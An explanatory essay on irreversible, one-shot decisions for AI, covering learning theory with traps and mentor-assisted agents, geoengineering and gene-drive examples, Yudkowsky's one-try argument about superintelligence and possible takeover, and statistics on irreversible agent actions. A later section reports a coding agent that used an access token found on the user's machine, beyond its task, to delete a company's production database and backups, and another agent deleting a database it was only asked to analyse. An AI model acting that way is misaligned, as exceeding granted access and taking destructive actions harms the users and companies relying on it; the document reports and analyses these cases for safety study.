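An AI could also use the records to choose its designs. Merrow and colleagues found that planners could know most of the warning signs, including the number of new steps, early in a project. An AI could not always tell which new step would fail, but it could often choose a design with fewer new steps. For some goals, though, every possible design might need many new steps.

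Someone deciding whether to trust an AI's next first attempt has to judge how relevant the human record is. Suppose ten of the AI's new rocket designs have all worked the first time. Based on those ten flights alone, Laplace's formula gives the eleventh design an 8% chance of failing. If she counts the 18 first flights by experienced companies, 6 of which failed, as equally good evidence about the AI, the chance rises to 7 in 30, or 23%. After 100 successes, the two estimates would be about 1% and 6%.

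## Learning when a mistake cannot be undone

A company that loses its first rocket can usually build another and correct the fault, but some failures leave no chance to try again. The possibility of such failures changes what an AI can learn by trial and error and which actions are worth trying.

Suppose an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, has a safe action that gives it 1 point per step forever. It can switch to an untried action, which it is 90% sure will give it 2 points per step. If it switches and is wrong, it will get 0 points per step forever and can never switch back.

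The untried action yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points per step on average, so an agent that maximises its expected reward will try it. If the 90% is accurate, one in ten of these agents will lose everything by making the correct decision, even if they are all ideal reasoners.

Now suppose the agent can switch back after one bad step. Over 1,000 steps, it loses 1 point if the trial fails and gains 1,000 if it succeeds, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 0.1%. If it can't switch back, the chance has to be above 50%. A learner that can always go back can therefore try almost everything at little risk, and most theories of learning describe such a learner.

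### Why guarantees assume a way back

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, the reward it missed compared with a good policy (a rule for choosing actions). An algorithm counts as successful if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Most algorithms achieve this by trying every kind of behaviour and keeping what works, which is a good method as long as no single mistake does too much harm.

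*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes how theorists make sure that an agent's mistakes can be undone. In some models, the agent's actions have no permanent effect on its surroundings. In others, the agent can get from any state to any other, and mathematicians call such an environment ergodic. A model may also return the agent to the start after each attempt.

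The real world contains traps, which in learning theory are states from which an agent can no longer reach good outcomes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most known guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or allow many fatal mistakes during training. A robot in a simulation can fall off a cliff thousands of times without harming anyone, but a surgical robot cannot learn that way on patients.

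Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons without any evidence about which is which. One leads to high reward forever and the other to a trap. If the agent presses the left button with probability q, it enters the trap with probability q when the trap is on the left and 1 − q when it is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no agent, however intelligent, can guarantee a better than even chance of avoiding the trap in both cases.

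### An agent that must try everything

Theorists can respond by lowering the standard. They can ignore what an agent has already lost and ask only whether it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it now is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version of this idea. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1:

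(best possible value from here) − (agent's value from here) → 0

"Value" means expected future reward on a scale from 0 to 1, with distant rewards counting for less. The condition must hold in every environment in some large class, such as all those a computer could simulate. The weak version requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero, so the agent may keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

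The words "from here" make the standard very lenient. All actions are equally bad inside a trap, so an agent that has fallen into one acts optimally whatever it does. The unlucky agent that switched to the untried action and now gets 0 points forever would meet the standard.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, described the first agent known to meet the strong standard in every environment a computer could simulate, provided the agent cares little about the distant future. They then proved that meeting even this lenient standard is dangerous.

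The proof is in Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It relies on their No Heaven assumption, that nothing the agent can do in its actual environment will bring it close to the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, they show that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than some fixed probability. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

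If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the power to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that has lost this power as incapacitated. A chess program can play just as well without this power, but an agent that acts in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities first, much as a driver who cannot crash whatever she does is probably not controlling the car.

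To see how the proof works, suppose the agent has pressed a red button five times with poor results and decides never to press it again. A second possible world has been identical so far, but there the sixth press would bring the maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits both worlds. If it is in the second world and never presses again, it will always fall far short of the best it could do, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.

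The standard covers every world that a computer could simulate, including this one, so the agent must press the button a sixth time. The same argument applies after the sixth press and every later one. It also applies to any longer plan that a computer could specify, so the agent must keep carrying out every such plan for as long as it has the opportunity. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

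The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward loses almost nothing by leaving the button alone. Leike had already described the underlying problem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016): an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

### Agents that settle for less

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, and this might take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem also does not apply to an agent that gives up on asymptotic optimality. As a child, one of the theorem's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although this meant that he might be missing something wonderful every day.

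An ideal reasoner can make the same choice. AIXI is an imagined agent that predicts by a method like Solomonoff's and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. In their example, an agent has a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 at first and may start giving 1 at some unknown step, but there is a 50% chance that it never will. Reward at each step counts for 10% less than at the step before.

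At the start, there is a 25% chance that the other action already gives a reward. Trying it once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it can be 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. One more trial would then lower its expected value to at most 0.455, so it should never try again. In about one case in 100, it will miss a better reward forever without finding out.

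The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance. A superhuman AI that knew enough physics might have good reason to dismiss the idea that the sixth press of a button brings endless bliss. The theorem shows that in a dangerous world, no agent can combine lasting safety with a guarantee of eventually acting optimally in every possible environment, unless it gives up most of its power to act. It therefore doesn't imply that superhuman AI would destroy itself.

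An agent that stops exploring when the odds look bad depends heavily on estimating those odds correctly. In the opening example, the untried action is worth trying if its true chance of success is 90%, but not if it is 40%, which would yield an average of only 0.8 points per step. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a simulation with two actions, one of which could be a trap. Ordinary Bayesian agents that started with far too low an estimate of the trap's probability kept choosing it, often with catastrophic results. A more cautious agent, which took the worst plausible odds seriously, had substantially higher regret when the world was fairly safe.

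### How small risks add up

Good odds at each step may still not be enough. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37, or 37%

An AI with a 1 in 1,000 risk of making an irreversible mistake at each step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 steps. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, it would have to keep the risk at each step to about 1 in 100,000.

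An agent can reduce its risk by learning, but the risk has to fall quickly. Suppose that the risk at step t is 1% divided by the square root of t. The average risk per step falls from 0.02% over the first 10,000 steps to 0.002% over the first million, but the agent has only a 14% chance of surviving 10,000 steps and about 2 chances in a billion of surviving a million. If the risk were 1% divided by t² instead, the agent would have a 98% chance of surviving forever.

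Plaut and colleagues therefore judge an agent by a product instead of an average:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here μ₁ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at the first step, μ₂ is the chance at the second step if the first went well, and so on up to step T. "Catastrophe" means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error as well as a disaster. The goal is for the agent's total extra risk to approach zero, not just its average risk per step.

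### Asking for help

An agent can learn about traps from someone who knows where they are instead of by falling into them. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it hands control to a mentor and watches. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. They also proved that the chance it hands over control falls to zero.

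They also tested a simplified Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid that contained rewards and traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help in about 7% of steps. The test was small and relied on a mentor who knew every trap. Mentee has no guarantee of overall safety, because it might still enter a trap while acting on what it has learned, which could be wrong.

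Plaut and colleagues set out to prove that an agent can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking her for help in a smaller and smaller share of situations. At each step of their model, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. The agent learns only by asking. It never finds out how risky an action was, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

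Asking less often is possible only if an answer about one situation is useful in others. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalisation:

extra risk from copying the mentor's action in another situation ≤ L × distance between the situations

L is a fixed number that shows how fast the mentor's advice becomes unreliable as situations become less similar.

Local generalisation is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a vanishing share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the situations lie along a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and L is 1. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section does not help the agent work out which is safe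 in any other.

Suppose the agent faces a million situations spread evenly along the line and may ask 1,000 questions. It can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 situations and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but with about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of avoiding one.

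A learner can do much better if the mentor follows a rule from a known and fairly simple set. With 1,024 possible rules, as for the coloured balls, a learner who saw every answer would make at most ten mistakes, but even ten would be far too many if each could be fatal. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues therefore limits both the number of mistakes and the harm from each one. It limits the number by following the rules that have matched the mentor best so far, and limits the harm by asking for help whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering.

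As the number of steps grows, this agent's total extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues conclude that an agent that can learn a task when mistakes are harmless can also learn it when mistakes are irreparable, as long as it can ask for help.

### From avoiding disaster to doing well

An agent could avoid disaster by copying a mentor who achieves nothing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. They measure the agent's regret by comparing its total reward with the mentor's when each runs separately from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap and the mentor doesn't, the agent's regret grows at every step afterwards. This standard is much stricter than asymptotic optimality, which the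 trapped agent would still meet.

Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that is always nearly as safe as the mentor, in the sense of the earlier model, also collects nearly as much reward. An agent whose actions rarely take it somewhere the mentor would not have gone ends up in much the same places and can collect much the same rewards. They say this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible mistakes and an unlimited variety of situations and cannot start again.

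The guarantee is of little practical use so far. Apart from constant factors, the share of steps on which the agent may need to ask is:

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Here T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, the agent may need help on about 3% of them if n is 1, 53% if n is 10, and 93% if n is 100. If n is 10, the share would fall to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. These are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected beforehand could lower them considerably.

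The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations without error, which no existing system can do. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray would normally indicate similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that treats the two cases as similar will be overconfident.

### Declining to act

A mentor may be too busy, too expensive or nonexistent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the agent either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The policy does well in the most familiar situation, and its reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

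Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent needs some caution here. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss, like the heavy-tailed accident costs with no upper limit.

But caution doesn't always help. Suppose an agent faces an extremely unfamiliar situation in each of 1,000 rounds. In one world the policy works everywhere, so an agent that never acts misses 1,000 points. In another the policy fails badly in such situations, and an agent that acts even once loses 999 points. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart without acting, so no strategy does well in both.

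Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does well if situations come independently from some fixed distribution. It acts only within a trusted distance of the most familiar situation, experimenting there and stopping wherever the results are clearly bad. The trusted distance grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million only doubles it, from about 6.9 to 13.8.

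Many real decisions differ from the model in two ways. Any loss in the model is finite, so enough later successes could make up for it, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a true trap would be different. Abstaining is also always safe in the model, but the doctor with the unconscious patient had no safe way to abstain.

### When no mentor knows more

People could be useful mentors to a superhuman AI even if they know less than it does about most of its work. In the grid experiment, the mentor's only skill was avoiding traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* contains a more general result for a finite number of possible environments, each with a finite number of states. The agent can approach the best possible performance if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

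This requires a mentor who knows which actions are safe. Suppose an AI proposes to release a new microbe that would break down plastic in the ocean. No ecologist has ever released one, so if the AI asks an ecologist what she would do, she can only answer that she would leave the ocean alone. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

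The ecologist could instead judge the AI's proposal and veto it if it looked dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think a veto works better than their own method if the mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, but they doubt that she always could. A dangerous series of actions might be so complicated and unfamiliar that a person would never carry it out herself and might not see the danger when an AI proposed it.

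If the AI has also never seen anything similar, it is in nearly the same position as the agent with two buttons. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and do not claim to have solved it. Their agent succeeds because the mentor supplies the missing information.

Few real choices come with so little information, however. People know without trying it that a fall from an aeroplane is deadly, because they have seen shorter falls and understand gravity. Before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, Hans Bethe judged that one would not ignite the atmosphere. The impossibility proofs describe worlds in which a learner can infer nothing about the next case from the last, but in the real world the same laws of physics apply to every microbe and every ocean. A superhuman AI would probably know more theory than any person and notice similarities that people miss. It might find, for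 example, that the new microbe depends on a nutrient that has limited the spread of hundreds of known species.

This is a good reason to expect a superhuman AI to face fewer blind choices than people do. But an AI also has to infer from old evidence which cases are similar and which theories apply. The developers of TGN1412 relied too much on tests in monkeys, and the designers of Castle Bravo relied too much on an incomplete model. An AI that made such a mistake would have no apparent reason to consult a mentor or take extra care, because the situation would look familiar.

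Minor accidents can reveal some of these mistakes in time. Plaut and colleagues mention a person who becomes more careful about food after surviving a bad case of food poisoning, though their model cannot yet represent this kind of learning. Cohen and colleagues compare it to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she may break an arm but not her neck, and by the time she grows up she should know which unfamiliar dangers to leave alone. This works when small accidents have the same causes as large ones. It would not work for a microbe that is harmless in a tank and spreads only in the open sea, because no minor accident would come first.

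Suppose better theory lets an AI reduce the chance of a trap from 10% to 0.1% whenever it takes an untried action. Each action would be a very good bet on its own, but if the AI took 1,000 of them and their risks were independent, it would still have a 63% chance of falling into at least one trap.

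## One-shot situations an advanced AI would face

How much one-shot errors would matter for a real AI depends on how often it took untried actions that it could not reverse. People can try to spot such actions beforehand by asking whether anything similar has been done before, whether a small-scale test is possible, and whether the action could be undone. The most dangerous decisions are those for which all three answers are no. A surgeon cannot undo her thousandth bypass operation, but she has a long record to guide her. An engineer can test an unfamiliar kettle design by building one and boiling water in it.

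### Large decisions an AI might have to make

Governments might one day ask a superhuman AI whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a method called stratospheric aerosol injection. Volcanic eruptions are a partial precedent. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so after it erupted in 1991. But nobody has ever sustained such cooling for decades.

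A small test of sunlight-reflecting particles could show how they clump together and how much light they reflect, but little about how they would affect the climate. Global temperature varies naturally by about 0.1 °C from year to year. If a test cooled the planet by only 0.01 °C, and the years varied independently, researchers would have to average about 400 years of data before the cooling was twice as large as the uncertainty. They could detect half a degree of cooling in a single year, but a test that large would amount to full deployment.

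The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so the decision is easy to reverse at first. Suppose greenhouse gases would otherwise warm the planet by 0.02 °C a year and the particles cancel all of that warming. Stopping after one year would bring back 0.02 °C, but stopping after 50 years would bring back 1 °C, probably most of it within a decade or so. Warming that fast could do more harm than the same warming spread over half a century.

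A gene drive is harder to reverse. An ordinary gene passes to half of an animal's offspring on average, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. If the copying is perfect, the animals mate at random and the drive doesn't harm its carriers, then:

share of gene copies without the drive after t generations = (1 − q)^(2^t)

If 1% of gene copies carry a gene drive at the start, the drive spreads to 92% of copies in eight generations, whereas an ordinary harmless gene would stay at about 1%. Biologists have tested gene drives on mosquitoes in cages, but a cage leaves out most of the other species that a release would affect. Trials outside the laboratory can also go wrong. In 1995, Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus on an island when it escaped to the mainland. Someone could try to stop a harmful gene drive by releasing another one, but that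 would be a second untested release.

An AI might also design a more capable successor to itself. People have built many generations of AI systems, and developers can test ideas on small models first. They can delete a bad model if nobody has copied it, but they can't undo what it has already done. If the successor then designs the next system, it may pass on a mistake that neither it nor the original AI has noticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025) think there is roughly an even chance that progress would keep accelerating if AI systems worked on AI software. People would then have less and less time to find such a mistake before the next generation is built.

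Space missions are hard to correct after launch. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. Suppose the senders find a mistake in a probe's instructions one year after launch. The probe is then 0.99 light years away, and a radio message gains on it by only 0.01 light years per year, so it would take 99 years to catch the probe in flight. A probe bound for a star ten light years away would arrive about eleven months before the correction, and if it had instructions to start building a settlement, it would already have begun.

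Political rules are usually easier to change. People have written hundreds of constitutions, and one city or province can often try out a rule before a whole country adopts it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could make some agreements permanent. Two countries could let AI systems enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both governments came to regret it. If the whole world adopted a constitution enforced this way, people would have no close precedent to learn from and no realistic way to test it on a small scale first, and they might be unable to reverse it.

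| Decision | Has anything like it happened? | Would a small test help? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with particles | Partly, after volcanic eruptions | For the particles, but hardly for the climate | Fairly easily at first, less safely after decades |
| Releasing a gene drive | Only in cages, though people have released other organisms that spread | Partly | Probably not |
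| Building a more capable AI | Yes, with less capable systems | Partly | Only before it spreads or does harm |
| Sending a probe to Mars | Yes, many times | Yes, for most parts | No |
| Settling another star system | No | Only closer to home | Probably not |
| Adopting a national constitution | Yes, many times | Often | Usually |

Most of these decisions do badly in one or two columns. Settling another star system is the only one that does badly in all three, though a permanent world constitution probably would too. Several entries are debatable because "anything like it" is vague. For example, the Pinatubo eruption is a good precedent for one year of cooling but a poor one for fifty.

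The three questions also leave out how much harm a mistake would do. A failed Mars probe cannot be repaired, but NASA can learn from it and build another, though the scientists who spent ten years on its instruments may never get another try.

### What two lost spacecraft suggest

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses spacecraft to argue that people will get only one real try at building an artificial superintelligence (ASI). One of his examples is NASA's $813 million Mars Observer probe, which launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars.

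According to Yudkowsky, the best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve on Mars Observer, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test parts in a vacuum chamber, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. But engineers could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth, and no Mars Observer had flown before.

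Yudkowsky's other spacecraft example is the Viking 1 lander, which engineers had built to accept new software by radio so that they could correct mistakes. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including a fix. Yudkowsky concludes that a repair system does not make a distant machine accessible, because the fault may be in the repair system itself.

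He thinks the first ASI would be a much harder case. If it had the wrong aims and enough power to kill everyone, nobody would survive to correct the mistake. People can learn safely only from weaker systems, which may behave differently because they could not win a fight. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

Yudkowsky does not claim that every error would be fatal. France could lose many battles without losing a war, but when Germany invaded through the lightly defended Ardennes forest in 1940, France fell before it could rebuild its defences. Similarly, a new shoe company can try many designs, but most founders get only one chance to make the company succeed.

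This argument is mainly about the people who build an ASI and the goals it would have. It does not settle how many one-shot decisions a well-meaning ASI would face. Even if people got everything right on their only try, the system might still lose a spacecraft. The two problems overlap when a well-meaning AI designs its own successor. Like the human builders, it can test its ideas only on systems weaker than the one it plans to build.

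The failures of the two spacecraft are also weak evidence about how a superhuman AI would perform. Overwriting the wrong part of the lander's memory was a mistake in logic, and an ideal reasoner with access to the software would have noticed it. The engineers of Mars Observer knew that the flight would last eleven months, so a better reasoner might have considered what a slow leak could do in that time and prevented the loss by choosing a different valve. The remaining danger would come from facts that nobody had measured, such as an unexpected reaction between two materials after months in space.

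Yudkowsky chose the two failures to illustrate his point, so they also can't be used to estimate how often careful first attempts fail. He accepts that space probes succeed more often than not, and gives much of the credit to engineers' ability to recognise projects that are too hard. A nuclear engineer, for example, would refuse to build a reactor whose only means of absorbing neutrons was plain water. A superhuman AI might be very good at refusing bad projects, which would reduce the number of one-shot decisions it took.

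### Does gradual progress allow several tries?

Yudkowsky made a similar argument with Nate Soares in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, who reviewed it for *Asterisk* magazine, thinks the claim that people get only one try depends on AI improving in a sudden leap. She writes that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Developers could learn from their mistakes with weaker systems and improve their methods as the systems improved.

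*Contra Collier on IABIED* agrees that slow progress would help, but argues that practice on an easier problem is not a second try at the hard one. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and there was time for only one attempt to deflect it, what people had learned from earlier spacecraft would be useful, but they would still have only one attempt. Similarly, weak AI systems might try to take over and fail, and people could learn from that, but they would still have no experience with a system strong enough to succeed.

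The reply is right about the number of tries. Collier's point is still important because practice can greatly change the one real try's chance of success, which is what people most need to know. In the rocket records, a third of experienced companies' first flights failed, less than half the rate for novices. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, both sides accept that there is a first critical try and that earlier experiments teach something, but they disagree about how much of that learning would carry over. The commenter thinks the essay's arguments cannot settle that.

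Gradual progress could also help a well-meaning AI with its own decisions. It might cool the planet by a hundredth of a degree before trying a tenth, or release an organism on one island before releasing it on a continent. But small steps, like minor accidents, help only if problems appear before it is too late to undo them.

### How many actions of today's agents are permanent?

Large decisions such as cooling the planet are rare, but AI agents already take huge numbers of small actions, some of which may be permanent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls from customers who had built software on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A tool call is a single use of an outside tool, such as running a program or sending a message. The researchers had Claude classify each call in context, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending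 an email to a customer.

That is about 8,000 actions, or one in 125. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, a task with 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they are probably concentrated in certain jobs. An agent that answers customer complaints may send an email every few steps, while one that edits a private draft may never take an irreversible action.

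Small classification errors could change the figure a lot. If Claude wrongly marked one in 200 reversible actions as irreversible and missed none of the irreversible ones, the true share would be about 0.3%. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading customers' data. Some actions may also have been simulated. For example, the researchers believe many apparent data thefts in their sample were security tests.

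Even a perfect count of irreversible actions would include some that are not one-shot situations. An agent that has sent a million emails cannot take any of them back, but it can learn from the replies. Anthropic also judged each call separately, which could miss permanent results that build up over many calls. For example, an agent could buy a little land every day, with each purchase easy to resell, and eventually force a village to move, perhaps permanently.

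The sample also reflects what people currently trust agents to do. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually test a change and restore the old version. Anthropic found that 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, though its checks showed that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. The figures come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. They can serve as a baseline for tracking how the share changes, but we can infer very little from them about a superhuman AI that runs factories or hospitals.

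### Agents that delete data by mistake

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor, was running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, it ran into a problem with login credentials and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The volume held the company's real data, and deleting it also removed the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage.

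The data were on servers run by Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's description of what happened. The agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer and used it to send a delete command straight to Railway's servers. The token gave the agent control of the whole account, much more than its task required.

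A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The command the agent used took effect immediately and had no undo. Railway still recovered the data, and has since added the 48-hour delay to that command.

This action is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the same command deletes data permanently. By that description, the agent's action was irreversible, but PocketOS got its data back. Whether someone can undo an action may depend more on the system around it than on the action itself, and engineers can often change that system with little effort.

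Other cases are less well documented. In the Railway forum post *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo complained that the company's own AI agent had deleted a database and its disk after being asked only to analyse a connection error. Nobody appears to have confirmed this publicly. Such reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how often agents delete the right things without anyone reporting it.

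AI companies have begun to test for this kind of mistake. In its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes tasks in which testers planted a user's changes and data where a careless agent would overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, scored 0.83 for avoiding this, slightly below the older GPT-5.5's 0.88. The smallest model scored 0.73. When OpenAI also required the agent to complete the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44.

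The testers set traps, so these scores are weak evidence of how often agents destroy data in ordinary work. OpenAI reports that serious cases, such as deleting important data, happen only occasionally when the models write code. GPT-5.6 may have scored lower partly because OpenAI trained it to work without the extra instructions to be cautious that it had given earlier models. OpenAI has since said that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as losing data.

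Better reasoning could prevent most of these mistakes, so a superhuman AI should make far fewer of them. An ideal reasoner in the PocketOS agent's place would have noticed that it did not know what the volume contained and checked before deleting it. But the cases also show that a permanent action can look routine to the system taking it. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a login problem and had no apparent reason to think it was making a one-shot decision.

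### A century of decisions in ten years

Decisions without precedent might become more common if AI speeds up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold in ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

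To show what rapid AI-driven progress could be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In that scenario, the project to build an atomic bomb starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the US had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

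MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that events would speed up while people and their institutions thought and learned no faster. If everything sped up equally, they point out, nothing would change. A superhuman AI would have less of this problem. If it thought 10 to 100 times faster than a person, as Amodei imagines, it could fit about 13 to 130 days of human thinking into a 31-hour crisis, but it would still have to wait for the other side to reply.

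Waiting for results could be a bigger problem for such a system than lack of time to think. The number of decisions that someone has to make without any feedback is roughly:

decisions made before the first result = decisions per year × years until a result

Suppose a society makes a certain kind of decision every ten years, and the effects of each take five years to appear. It sees each result well before the next decision. If the decisions come ten times as often but the effects still take five years, the society makes five decisions before it sees the result of the first. It could then make the same mistake in all five, when previously it would have made it only once. Forests, the climate and children's development would probably not speed up just because research did.

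A superhuman AI could recommend waiting, and for some decisions that would be the best advice. It might also find early signs of trouble, so people would not have to wait the full five years. The risk would be greatest when delay was also dangerous, for instance if a new disease was spreading and the only promising treatment could cause harm years later.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on a forecast that MacAskill and Moorhouse published in March 2025, which extends existing trends far beyond the observed range. To allow for slow experiments, they assume that research effort would have to grow ten times more than it otherwise would.

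They also expect research to speed up most in subjects such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Mistakes in mathematics and software are often easy to find and correct. A tenfold increase in the pace of technology might therefore produce much less than a tenfold increase in one-shot decisions. Nobody has counted how many such decisions people made in the last century, so there is no reliable baseline for estimating the future number.

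## Why more capable AI may be given less charted problems

How often an AI has to decide without precedent also depends on what people ask it to do. A hospital may give its hardest operations to its best surgeon, who could then lose more patients than a colleague with only routine cases. If people assign tasks to AI systems the same way, a better system could fail more often than a worse one. This is a selection effect, because the failure rate reflects which tasks a system is given as well as how good it is.

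### A better system that fails more often

Suppose System A fails on 1% of familiar tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones. System B fails on only 0.2% and 10%, so it is better at both. But only 5% of A's work is unfamiliar, compared with 40% of B's. Their overall failure rates are:

A: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

B: 0.60 × 0.2% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.12%

B fails about twice as often as A, although it would do better than A at any mix of work:

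| | With A's mix of work | With B's mix of work |
|---|---|---|
| System A fails on | 1.95% | 8.6% |
| System B fails on | 0.69% | 4.12% |

B's overall failure rate exceeds A's once more than about 18% of B's work is unfamiliar. Someone who saw only the overall rates would then wrongly conclude that A was the better system.

B may still be well worth using. In 1,000 tasks, it succeeds at 360 unfamiliar ones, while A succeeds at only 40. But about 97% of B's failures happen on unfamiliar tasks, compared with about half of A's. On these tasks, people have the fewest records to help them anticipate errors, and they may not know in advance whether a mistake can be undone.

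Unfamiliar tasks also become familiar with practice. If B kept doing the same work and got feedback, its failure rate would fall towards 0.2%. It would stay high only if people kept moving B to new problems.

### The incompetence gap

In a January 2025 forum post, *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, juggins (2025) argued that AI will keep making mistakes however capable it becomes. The post uses the term "incompetence gap" for the distance between what a system attempts and what it can do reliably. Readers objected to most of the argument's premises.

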